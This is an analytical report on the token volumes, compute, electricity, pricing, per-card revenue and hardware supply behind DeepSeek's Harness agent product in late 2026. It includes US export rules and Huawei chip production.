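Harness processes far more tokens a day than all of DeepSeek's services did in February 2025, but the amount of calculation has grown much less. The table counts two calculations per active parameter for each new input token and each output token. DeepSeek's 2025 models, V3 and R1, had 37 billion active parameters for both input and output.

| | All DeepSeek services, February 2025 | Harness, November 2026 (estimate) | Increase |
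|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 776 billion | 92 trillion | 119-fold |
| New input | 266 billion | 2.6 trillion | 9.6-fold |
| Calculations in prefill | 2.0 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.1-fold |
| Output | 168 billion | 390 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Calculations in decode | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² | about the same |
| All calculations | 3.2 × 10²² | 5.4 × 10²² | 1.7-fold |

With caching, new input increases only about tenfold. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters per input token, compared with 37 billion for the older models, so Harness's prefill would take only about twice as much calculation as DeepSeek's entire prefill on that day in 2025. With the 98.8 percent cache hit rate from DeepSeek's September estimate, it would take slightly less calculation than in 2025.

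The comparison leaves out attention, which could shift the result in either direction, since contexts are now much longer but V4.1 Flash attends to them more selectively. It also leaves out storing and moving the cache, which must have increased much more than twofold. Harness's demand for storage and network hardware has probably grown faster than its demand for calculation.

### Electricity

If each card draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the machine, network and cooling, the 2,200 to 6,000 Ascend cards would draw about 4 to 12 megawatts, and the 850 to 2,400 comparison cards about 2 to 5 megawatts. The upper figures are on the high side because they count lightly loaded cards as if they drew full power.

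This is between 1 and 8 watts around the clock for each of the 1.54 million daily users, about as much as an LED light bulb uses. This figure excludes the storage system, the users' own computers and the electricity DeepSeek used to train the model.

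## What the tokens cost users and earn DeepSeek

At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the average Harness user's 60 million tokens a day cost about 4 yuan, or 60 US cents. For all 1.54 million users, the total is about 6.2 million yuan a day. Without caching, the same tokens would cost about 15 times as much.

### Current prices

The current prices took effect on 10 September, when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. TechNode (2026) gives them in yuan and Franzen in dollars.

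| Per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.02 yuan ($0.003) | 0.04 yuan ($0.006) |
| New input | 1 yuan ($0.15) | 2 yuan ($0.30) |
| Output | 4 yuan ($0.60) | 8 yuan ($1.20) |

DeepSeek's September estimate of what its 6 yuan login credit would buy confirms the off-peak column:

120 × 0.02 + 1.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 4 = 5.96 yuan

On 26 November, OpenRouter still listed the prices for new input and output, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). Its listing showed $0.02 and $0.108 until 17 November, probably because other companies also host the open model and charge less for it.

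A version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* that predates V4.1 Flash lists peak hours as 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday. These hours make up 35 of the 168 in a week. A working day in the United States falls entirely outside peak hours.

### The bill for 60 million tokens

The table assumes that 0.5 percent of the tokens are output and that 97.2 percent of the input is cached, as in DeepSeek's December data.

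| | Tokens | Off-peak cost | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 58.0 million | 1.16 yuan | 29% |
| New input | 1.67 million | 1.67 yuan | 41% |
| Output | 0.3 million | 1.20 yuan | 30% |
| Total | 60 million | 4.03 yuan | |

The input costs about 2.8 yuan, compared with nearly 60 yuan if none of it were cached. For all users, the input costs about 4.4 million yuan a day and the output another 1.8 million.

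The bill depends on the mix of tokens. At the mix DeepSeek estimated in September for typical agent work, 60 million tokens cost 2.9 yuan. If output were 1 percent of the total, they would cost 5.2 yuan. A cache hit rate of 90 percent would raise the bill to about 8 yuan, so a user with a badly designed plug-in that keeps breaking the cache match could notice the higher bill.

The tokens' value also depends on the time of day. Those DeepSeek counted on Wednesday 4 November would have been worth about 8 million yuan if traffic was spread evenly over 24 hours, and nearly 10 million if 60 percent of it came in peak hours.

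A million Harness tokens cost an average of about one US cent off-peak across all three types. The average for agents on OpenRouter in early November was 12 cents.

### The August price rise

On 13 August, the day it released Harness, DeepSeek announced that its prices would rise steeply and vary by time of day. The price of V4 Flash output, for example, rose from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak hours (Fortune, 2026).

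The earlier prices in the table come from *DeepSeek API*, a price-comparison page on token-plan.pages.dev, and the August prices come from DeepSeek's dollar list, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Yuan per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash before the rise | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| V4 Flash from August, off-peak / peak | 0.05 / 0.10 | 1.5 / 3 | 4.5 / 9 |
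| V4.1 Flash from September, off-peak / peak | 0.02 / 0.04 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 8 |
| V4 Pro before the rise | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| V4 Pro from August, off-peak / peak | 0.15 / 0.30 | 4.5 / 9 | 13.5 / 27 |

The price of V4 Pro at peak tripled for new input, rose 4.5-fold for output and rose 12-fold for cached input. Cached input takes little calculation but uses storage, fast memory on the cards and network capacity, so a shortage of computing power alone would not explain why its price rose most.

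Leiphone's *DeepSeek 为什么把缓存涨了 11 倍？* argues that these were the scarce resources and calls the price rise a "storage tax". Because cached input was cheap, developers had been putting whole code repositories and long agent logs into the context. At busy times, new requests filled the cards' memory and pushed out other users' stored results. The system then had to reload those results from slower disks or compute them again, while expensive cards waited for data.

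Leiphone's account is an outsider's explanation. According to a 钛媒体 columnist, DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more sensibly, but it didn't specify which resources. The prices still fit Leiphone's account fairly well, especially the September cut, which came with V4.1 Flash's much smaller cache. Compared with V4 Flash's August prices, cached input became 60 percent cheaper, new input 33 percent and output only 11 percent. DeepSeek (2026) attributed the cut to the new model's more efficient architecture.

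Disk space was probably not the main problem. A 15.36-terabyte drive costs about 6,000 yuan, according to Leiphone, so the roughly 7,300 drives needed for DeepSeek's 100 PiB of storage would cost about 44 million yuan, not counting servers and spare copies. Harness's cached input is worth about 1.8 million yuan a day at current off-peak prices, enough to pay for the drives in 25 days. Higher prices at busy hours also suggest a shortage of memory and bandwidth, since the disks are about equally full day and night. DeepSeek must have been short of cards as well, or it would have had less reason to raise the other two prices so much.

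V4 Pro users benefited most from the September change, because DeepSeek began charging them Flash prices on the 14th. At August's off-peak prices, 60 million tokens on V4 Pro cost about 20 yuan.

### Revenue per card

In October, DeepSeek reported revenue of $38 per card per hour for the cluster with a throughput of 155 trillion tokens a day. In December, it reported 117.9 yuan for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 318.1 yuan for the unnamed comparison card, probably an Nvidia B200. The October figure, about 260 yuan, is between the two, possibly because the cluster contained both kinds of card or processed a different mix of tokens.

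All three figures are calculated from off-peak prices, and none is money received. 腾讯科技 describes the $38 as theoretical billing, meaning the number of tokens processed multiplied by the public API prices. The December figures also assume that the cards run at 80 percent of full load. 大G看科技 points out that the Ascend card would bring in 235.8 yuan an hour at the peak prices in force when DeepSeek collected the December data.

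大G看科技 also divides the 117.9 yuan into 41 percent from cached input and 59 percent from new input, which leaves nothing for output. The December throughput figures show why this can't be right. At full load, an Ascend card doing prefill handles 3.25 billion cached tokens and 94 million new ones an hour:

3,253 × 0.02 + 93.7 × 1 ≈ 159 yuan

At 80 percent load that is 127 yuan, more than the 117.9 yuan DeepSeek reported. The reported figure must therefore be an average that includes the cards doing decode, which earn less. 钛媒体's columnist read a rate of 8,400 output tokens per second from DeepSeek's charts. At that rate and the same load, a decode card would earn 97 yuan an hour. If 70 percent of the cards do prefill and 30 percent do decode, the average is 117.9 yuan.

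| Source of the 117.9 yuan | 大G看科技 | With output included |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 41% | 31% |
| New input | 59% | 44% |
| Output | – | 25% |

In this reconstruction, output is about 0.39 percent of all tokens. The same calculation for the comparison card gives 0.36 percent. Both are close to the 0.43 percent in DeepSeek's September estimate, although neither calculation uses that estimate.

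The ratio between the two cards' revenues also shows that DeepSeek counted income from output. 中财网 reports that the Ascend card has 33 percent of the competitor's throughput in prefill and 42 percent in decode. Its revenue is 37 percent of the competitor's, but would be 33 percent if DeepSeek had counted only income from input.

### Why revenue is not profit

A later brief from 中财网 calls the 117.9 yuan a cost, but the figure is for revenue. DeepSeek hasn't published its costs, though the brief gives monthly rents of 90,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT machine and 335,000 yuan for a B200 machine. If each machine has eight cards, the rent per card is about 16 yuan an hour for the Ascend and 58 yuan for the B200. At list prices, each yuan of rent would then bring in 7.5 yuan on the Ascend and 5.5 yuan on the B200.

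Estimates like these have led to very high claims about margins. 龙, in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, reports one by Zephyr, an investment researcher who posts on X. Zephyr assumed a mix of 97 percent cached input, 2 percent new input and 1 percent output, which gives $49 per card per hour at full load. With DeepSeek's $38 and a rent of $1.50 to $6, Zephyr calculated a gross margin of 84 to 96 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the B200 rent in 中财网's brief works out at about $8.50, which would lower the margin to 78 percent.

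Even the 78 percent figure excludes the cost of storage, staff, idle cards and model development. Development can cost as much as serving users. 腾讯科技 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that research and development took $8.3 billion of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

These margins also depend on somebody paying for every token. DeepSeek published a similar calculation in early 2025, with theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day against $87,072 in GPU rental. According to Capital Brief, it acknowledged that actual revenue was "substantially lower" because the website and app were free and developers paid less off-peak.

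DeepSeek may still make money on its API. In a hypothetical example from 腾讯科技, a card that costs $10 an hour to run breaks even if customers pay for 26 percent of the $38. But DeepSeek has not said what share of its traffic customers pay for.

### Strong demand or nearly free repetition?

The 92 trillion tokens could mean that people have a great deal of work for agents, or that agents resend huge amounts of text because it costs almost nothing. Resending a fully cached context of 98,440 tokens costs 0.002 yuan off-peak. If Harness users cut their cached input in half, the daily total would fall by about 44 trillion tokens, but their combined bill by only 14 percent. Few people would spend time shortening contexts to save about half a yuan a day. Leiphone's account of developers filling their contexts suggests that the low price led at least some of them to do so.

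The cost of the tokens is a better sign of demand. At off-peak list prices, Harness's traffic in November was worth about $930,000 a day. This was only 1.7 times the theoretical daily revenue DeepSeek reported for all its services in early 2025, although Harness used 119 times as many tokens. It is still a lot for one product less than three months after its release. About 70 percent of the value comes from new input and output, which are harder to explain as careless repetition, though an agent stuck in a loop produces them too.

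Other evidence of demand is weaker. DeepSeek's models led OpenRouter's weekly ranking for six weeks in a row, with 100 trillion tokens in one week, according to 大G看科技. Customers there can easily switch models, so the ranking may show that they prefer DeepSeek's, but it may also reflect low prices, since DeepSeek's models are among the cheapest. A businessman who resells tokens told 腾讯科技 that demand from small and medium-sized companies had surged in recent months, but he profits from that demand and was considering expanding.

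Free credit accounts for some of the use. DeepSeek draws on an account's granted balance before the user's own money, so new users' first tokens are free but still count toward the 92 trillion. The 6 yuan login credit covers only about two days of average use, so it could not have sustained 92 trillion tokens a day for long unless a large share of each day's users were new.

It is hard to tell how price changes affected Harness use, because DeepSeek published no token total before November. The September price cut may have attracted users, but the number of daily users rose 5.7-fold between 30 September and 4 November while prices stayed the same. The new desktop version and the publicity around it probably contributed more to that growth.

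OpenRouter's price elasticity gives a rough estimate of how a price increase would affect token use. Doubling every price would cut use by a little over half at the fourth-quarter elasticity of 1.2, and eliminate nearly all of it at the second-quarter value of 5.5. Both estimates apply the elasticity beyond the conditions it was based on, which were smaller price changes and customers who can switch models easily. Harness users can switch too, since the software also works with DeepSeek's competitors, so part of any drop would be work moving to other providers.

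## Where DeepSeek gets its computing capacity

DeepSeek has not published how many AI cards it owns or rents. The best available figure is from July 2026, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 cards. That many cards would handle Harness's November traffic several times over, but it is far fewer than he said the largest models need for training.

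| | Size | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI cards | About 20,000 H100 equivalents | July 2026 | Press accounts of an investor meeting |
| Nvidia Blackwell cards | Unknown | Models released since April 2026 | Outside analysis of published models |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT cards in service | Unknown | 1 December 2026 | DeepSeek's own statement |
| Huawei cards for training | Unknown | Expected from late 2026 | Press report citing two unnamed people |
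| Data center in Ulanqab | 1 gigawatt planned | 30 July 2026 | Press report citing unnamed people |

### Nvidia cards

Most of the 20,000 H100 equivalents had arrived in the month or two before the meeting, and DeepSeek was still expanding quickly, according to Naslovi.net's *DeepSeek: 1 NVIDIA GB300 GPU = 4 Huawei Ascend 950 GPUs* (2026). An "H100 equivalent" is a unit for adding up different cards, so the figure doesn't show how many of the cards came from Nvidia. Nor does it show how many DeepSeek owned. Amanda Liang (2026), in *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute*, took the company's June job advertisements as a sign that it wanted to rely less on renting.

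The strongest public evidence that DeepSeek uses Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips comes from its models. Training starts from random initial values, and traces of them remain in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November, recovered such traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched Blackwell, and a test on physical Blackwell chips confirmed the match. This shows that Blackwell chips generated the model's initial values, which makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that the model was trained on them. It can't show where the chips were or who owned them.

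DeepSeek has also published speed measurements for the B200, so it must have had access to at least some of these cards.

### Huawei cards in service

DeepSeek's clearest statement about its hardware came on 1 December, when it said that its Huawei Ascend 950DT system was carrying large-scale user traffic for V4.1 Flash. It did not say how many cards the system had.

大G看科技's *英伟达叫停东南亚四国发货* (2026) states that V4 now runs entirely on Ascend. That is probably wrong if it refers to all of DeepSeek's traffic, since the revenue per card that DeepSeek reported in October suggests a cluster of mostly Nvidia cards. The same commentary notes that DeepSeek's software can switch between Ascend and Nvidia by changing one setting, so the company can use whichever cards it can get.

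### The planned data center in Ulanqab

Bloomberg reported on 30 July that DeepSeek planned a 1-gigawatt data centre campus in Ulanqab, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026). Ulanqab is a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap land and electricity and a cool climate. In early December, 大G看科技 described DeepSeek as building there on a large scale but gave no details. The campus is very unlikely to have served any of November's traffic, because it was still being planned in July.

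A 1-gigawatt campus would power about 500,000 cards at 2 kilowatts each. Harness's November traffic would need at most 6,000 Ascend cards, so a campus of this size makes sense only for training or for much greater use.

DeepSeek's project is easy to confuse with one in the same city by Envision, a green-technology company. Envision opened a campus there on 6 August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Computing capacity across the surrounding region of Inner Mongolia nearly quadrupled in less than two years, according to *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (Yan, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

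### US export rules and the loss of rented cards

A lack of money probably doesn't limit DeepSeek's supply of computing capacity. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round, according to Jiemian's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). 大G看科技 puts the cost of hardware for a ByteDance project with 36,000 B200 cards at over $2.5 billion. At that price, DeepSeek's funding would buy around 100,000 B200 cards.

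US law requires exporters to get a license before supplying advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, such as DeepSeek, even if the chips are going to another country. Nvidia still sells some cards in China. It shipped 678,000 there in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by 大G看科技.

Until November, Chinese companies could get around the limits by renting chips in data centers abroad, such as in Malaysia, and using them over the internet. This was mostly legal because US rules covered the movement of goods, not remote use. The think tank IFP, whose estimate 大G看科技 also cites, expected Chinese companies to have remote access to about 1.05 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

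The event behind the Chinese reports of lost computing power is a US rule that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes two main changes:

- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
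- They also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US company that meets certain conditions.

The threshold for a "significant volume" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. A chip's TPP is roughly its rated speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it calculates with. For a B200:

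4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 cards

Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) puts the limit for a foreign data center without a license at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's older H200 cards. Harness would need 850 to 2,400 B200 cards, so no single foreign data center could run it without a license. Three to eight separate sites could, provided they had no other Chinese customers. The limit applies to the combined total of data centers that are networked to work as one.

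Under the rule, data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they keep renting to those companies without one, they risk losing access to future exports.

Suppliers acted before the rule required them to. 大G看科技 cites a Financial Times report of 26 November that Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Earlier in November, before the rule appeared, Tencent had lost a five-year, $7 billion lease of about 100,000 AI chips from Oracle after US officials raised concerns.

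None of these reports mentions a DeepSeek lease, so its direct loss is unknown. Harness may have lost little or nothing. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) found that many Chinese companies train their models abroad but serve users from data centers at home. If DeepSeek does the same, the rule threatens the training of its next model more than its current service.

The indirect effect may be larger, because ByteDance, Alibaba and others would compete with DeepSeek for Huawei cards to replace the Southeast Asian capacity. According to estimates cited by 大G看科技, replacing it would take 500,000 to 620,000 high-end Chinese cards, nearly a year's supply.

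### How many cards Huawei can make

Huawei has not published its production capacity. According to IDC, it shipped 572,000 Ascend cards in the first half of 2026, or 28 percent of the Chinese market. That total presumably includes older and weaker models, so the number of Ascend 950 cards must be smaller.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, may be the tightest limit. 大G看科技 reports that only 20 to 30 percent of Chinese-made HBM3E, a recent type of this memory, is usable. A year's output would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 finished cards. At that rate, filling a 1-gigawatt campus would take all the country's output for about two years.

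Huawei also has to use imperfect parts. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sorts both by quality and combines weaker processors with weaker memory, which is why the Ascend 950 has many versions. Nvidia sorts only its processors. "Ascend 950" therefore covers cards of different speeds, and DeepSeek's throughput figures apply only to the version it tested.

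Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in October that the supply of its Ascend chips was far from meeting domestic demand. He expected global supply and demand to balance only in 2029, and perhaps later in China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and that this share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory.

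### Why Huawei and DeepSeek need each other

Shan and Patel argue that neither Huawei nor DeepSeek can replace Nvidia alone. Huawei makes chips and the basic software for them, but it has no leading AI lab to prove that the chips can train and run the best models. DeepSeek has the models and the engineers but can't buy enough computing power. On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel see this release as a product of the exchange between the two companies. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

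DeepSeek is also helping to shape Huawei's future processors, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, describes the relationship as reportedly closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer.

The arrangement lets DeepSeek influence what Huawei's next chips do well and gives Huawei a demanding customer. However, it doesn't increase the supply of memory, and DeepSeek's public code also makes Ascend cards more useful to DeepSeek's competitors.

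Several reports say that DeepSeek will train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng told investors he expected the first Huawei training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. 赵 cites multiple sources saying that DeepSeek would use the next generation of Ascend, which could mean the Ascend 960. Huawei announced production plans for the 960 in September, but chips delivered in late 2026 would more likely be 950s. DeepSeek has not confirmed either report.

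Training a model is harder than serving it to users. Thousands of cards must work on one calculation, with fast connections between them and quick recovery when some fail, as Huxiu's *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (2026) points out. DeepSeek's success at running V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips is therefore only weak evidence that it can train a larger model on them.

### Is DeepSeek short of cards?

DeepSeek is almost certainly short of computing power for training. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China trails the United States in AI by 6 to 18 months, mainly because it has less computing power, according to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026). He also said that DeepSeek's hardware could support only models of around 10 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達* (TechNews, 2026). He presumably meant active parameters, since V4.1 Flash has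 552 billion in total. Liang was talking to investors, so he had a reason to stress what more money could buy, but the small number of active parameters in V4.1 Flash fits his account.

The evidence on DeepSeek's capacity for serving users is mixed. In mid-November, some people using its free app or website began seeing a message that they had reached their usage limit. Sina Tech's *Agnes破解算力困局，不加卡，长文本预填充提速至3.54倍！* (2026) links the limits to a general shortage of AI cards but gives no explanation from DeepSeek. It is also a promotional article for another company's method of getting more work out of existing cards.

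The limits may have other causes. Free chats bring in no money, so DeepSeek might want to favor paid traffic even if it had spare cards. Limits also stop people from running automated programs through the free service, and they could prepare users for a paid version. The US rule is an unlikely cause, because its deadline for existing rentals was three months away.

Peak-hour pricing is similarly ambiguous. Charging double at busy times suggests that cards are scarce then, but it can save money even for a company with enough cards, because spreading traffic more evenly reduces the hardware needed. DeepSeek also cut its prices in September, which would be odd if it could barely serve its existing customers.

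Another possible sign is that DeepSeek switched V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, which saves a lot of computing power, but it presented the switch as temporary.

Long waits would be stronger evidence of a card shortage. In DeepSeek's December data, 90 percent of replies began within half a second, even at peak hours, so that system had no serious queue at the time. But DeepSeek chose which data to publish, and other systems may have been slower. Outages are harder to interpret, because a software fault can stop a service that has plenty of cards.

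Moonshot AI had an acute shortage of computing capacity after it released its K3 model in July. Three days after the release, it stopped accepting new subscribers because requests were close to its cluster's limit. Harness, by contrast, was able to add more than a million daily users in October and early November.

### What two or three more doublings would require

Daily users rose 3.6-fold between 7 October and 4 November, which is a doubling about every 15 days. At that pace, two more doublings would take a month and three would take about six and a half weeks.

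The table assumes each user keeps using 60 million tokens a day. The last column compares the Nvidia cards needed with DeepSeek's total hardware in July. About 8,800 B200 cards have the same combined rated speed as 20,000 H100 equivalents.

| | Daily users | Tokens per day | Ascend 950DT cards | B200-type cards | Share of July hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 1.54 million | 92 trillion | 2,200–6,000 | 850–2,400 | 10–27% |
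| One doubling | 3.1 million | 184 trillion | 4,400–12,000 | 1,700–4,800 | 19–55% |
| Two doublings | 6.2 million | 368 trillion | 8,800–24,000 | 3,400–9,600 | 39–109% |
| Three doublings | 12.3 million | 736 trillion | 17,600–48,000 | 6,800–19,200 | 77–218% |

DeepSeek could probably manage one doubling with the hardware it had in July. Three doublings would take most or all of that hardware, and possibly more than twice as much. If DeepSeek used only Ascend cards, three doublings would need 6 to 19 percent of the 250,000 to 300,000 cards that China's memory output allows in a year. A favored customer could get that many, but they would have to arrive within weeks to keep up with October's growth.

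Growth that fast seldom lasts, and it had already slowed since the first week of October, when the number of users was growing fast enough to double in under 11 days. The new desktop version and free credit brought in many people who may not stay. Later users are also likely to have less work for an agent than the first enthusiasts, so tokens could grow more slowly than users. If average use fell to 30 million tokens a day per user, the number of users could double once without requiring more cards.

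DeepSeek can also slow growth itself by raising prices or limiting use, which would push some Harness users to other companies' models.

On the other hand, if more people ran scheduled tasks and teams of agents, total use could double without any new users.

### What else needs the cards

Harness shares DeepSeek's hardware with the chat app and other programs that use the API. DeepSeek reported a rate of 155 trillion tokens a day for one cluster on 20 October, which gives a rough idea of the size of these other uses. If growth was steady, Harness had about 780,000 daily users on that date, and at 60 million tokens each they used about 47 trillion tokens a day. Even if all of Harness's traffic went through that cluster, about 108 trillion would remain for other uses.

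The remainder would be smaller if DeepSeek measured the rate in busy hours. Still, other traffic was probably at least as large as Harness's in October, and serving it would take a similar number of cards if it had the same mix of tokens.

A larger model could add as much demand as a surge in users. If half of Harness's tokens moved to a V4.1 Pro that took four times as much card time per token, DeepSeek would need 2.5 times as many cards, even if Harness gained no users.

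Training needs far more than any of these. Liang Wenfeng estimated that training a model as large as the world's biggest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 cards or 200,000 Ascend 950s. The Ascend figure is 33 to 90 times what Harness needed in November, and at least four times what it would need after three doublings. At 2 kilowatts each, the 200,000 Ascend cards would draw 400 megawatts, or two-fifths of the capacity planned for Ulanqab.

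Cards too slow or too poorly connected for training can still handle inference, which means running finished models for users. 大G看科技 reports that China's AI computing centers use about 30 percent of their GPU capacity on average, while the rental price of H100 cards keeps rising. Many of these centers were built for inference. DeepSeek could in principle rent some of their idle capacity for Harness and keep its best cards for training, though DeepSeek's software may not run well on the centers' hardware.

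### Will better efficiency reduce the need for chips?

V4.1 Flash and its cache let DeepSeek serve far more tokens with each card. Huxiu argues that such methods ease China's shortage of computing capacity but can't replace hardware.

The opposing view is that cheaper tokens lead people to use so many more that total demand for chips rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

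The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly use responds to price. Suppose that a better model halves both the card time per token and the price. If the elasticity is ε, use is multiplied by 2^ε and the number of cards by 2^ε ÷ 2:

| Elasticity | Use after the price halves | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times | no change |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
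| 5.5 | 45 times | 23 times |

The last two values are OpenRouter's estimates for the fourth and second quarters of 2026. At 1.2, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the need for cards rises by 15 percent. The estimates may be too high for this purpose because part of the extra use comes from customers who switch from a competitor, which increases DeepSeek's need for chips but reduces the competitor's.

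The result also changes if DeepSeek keeps some of the savings. An average user's 60 million tokens cost about 6.8 yuan at V4 Flash's off-peak prices in August, and have cost 4 yuan on V4.1 Flash since September. With an elasticity of 1.2, that price cut would raise use by about 86 percent, so DeepSeek would need fewer cards only if V4.1 Flash took at least 46 percent less card time per token.

DeepSeek's own history supports the view that greater efficiency doesn't reduce total computation. In November 2026, Harness needed about one-seventieth as much computation per token as DeepSeek's services had in February 2025, but more in total than all of those services combined. Low prices were only part of the reason for this growth, since agents capable of long tasks were hardly available in early 2025.

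At October's growth rate, a model that needed half the card time per token would offset only 15 days of new users. If growth stopped, the same improvement would free half of Harness's cards, which DeepSeek could use for training.
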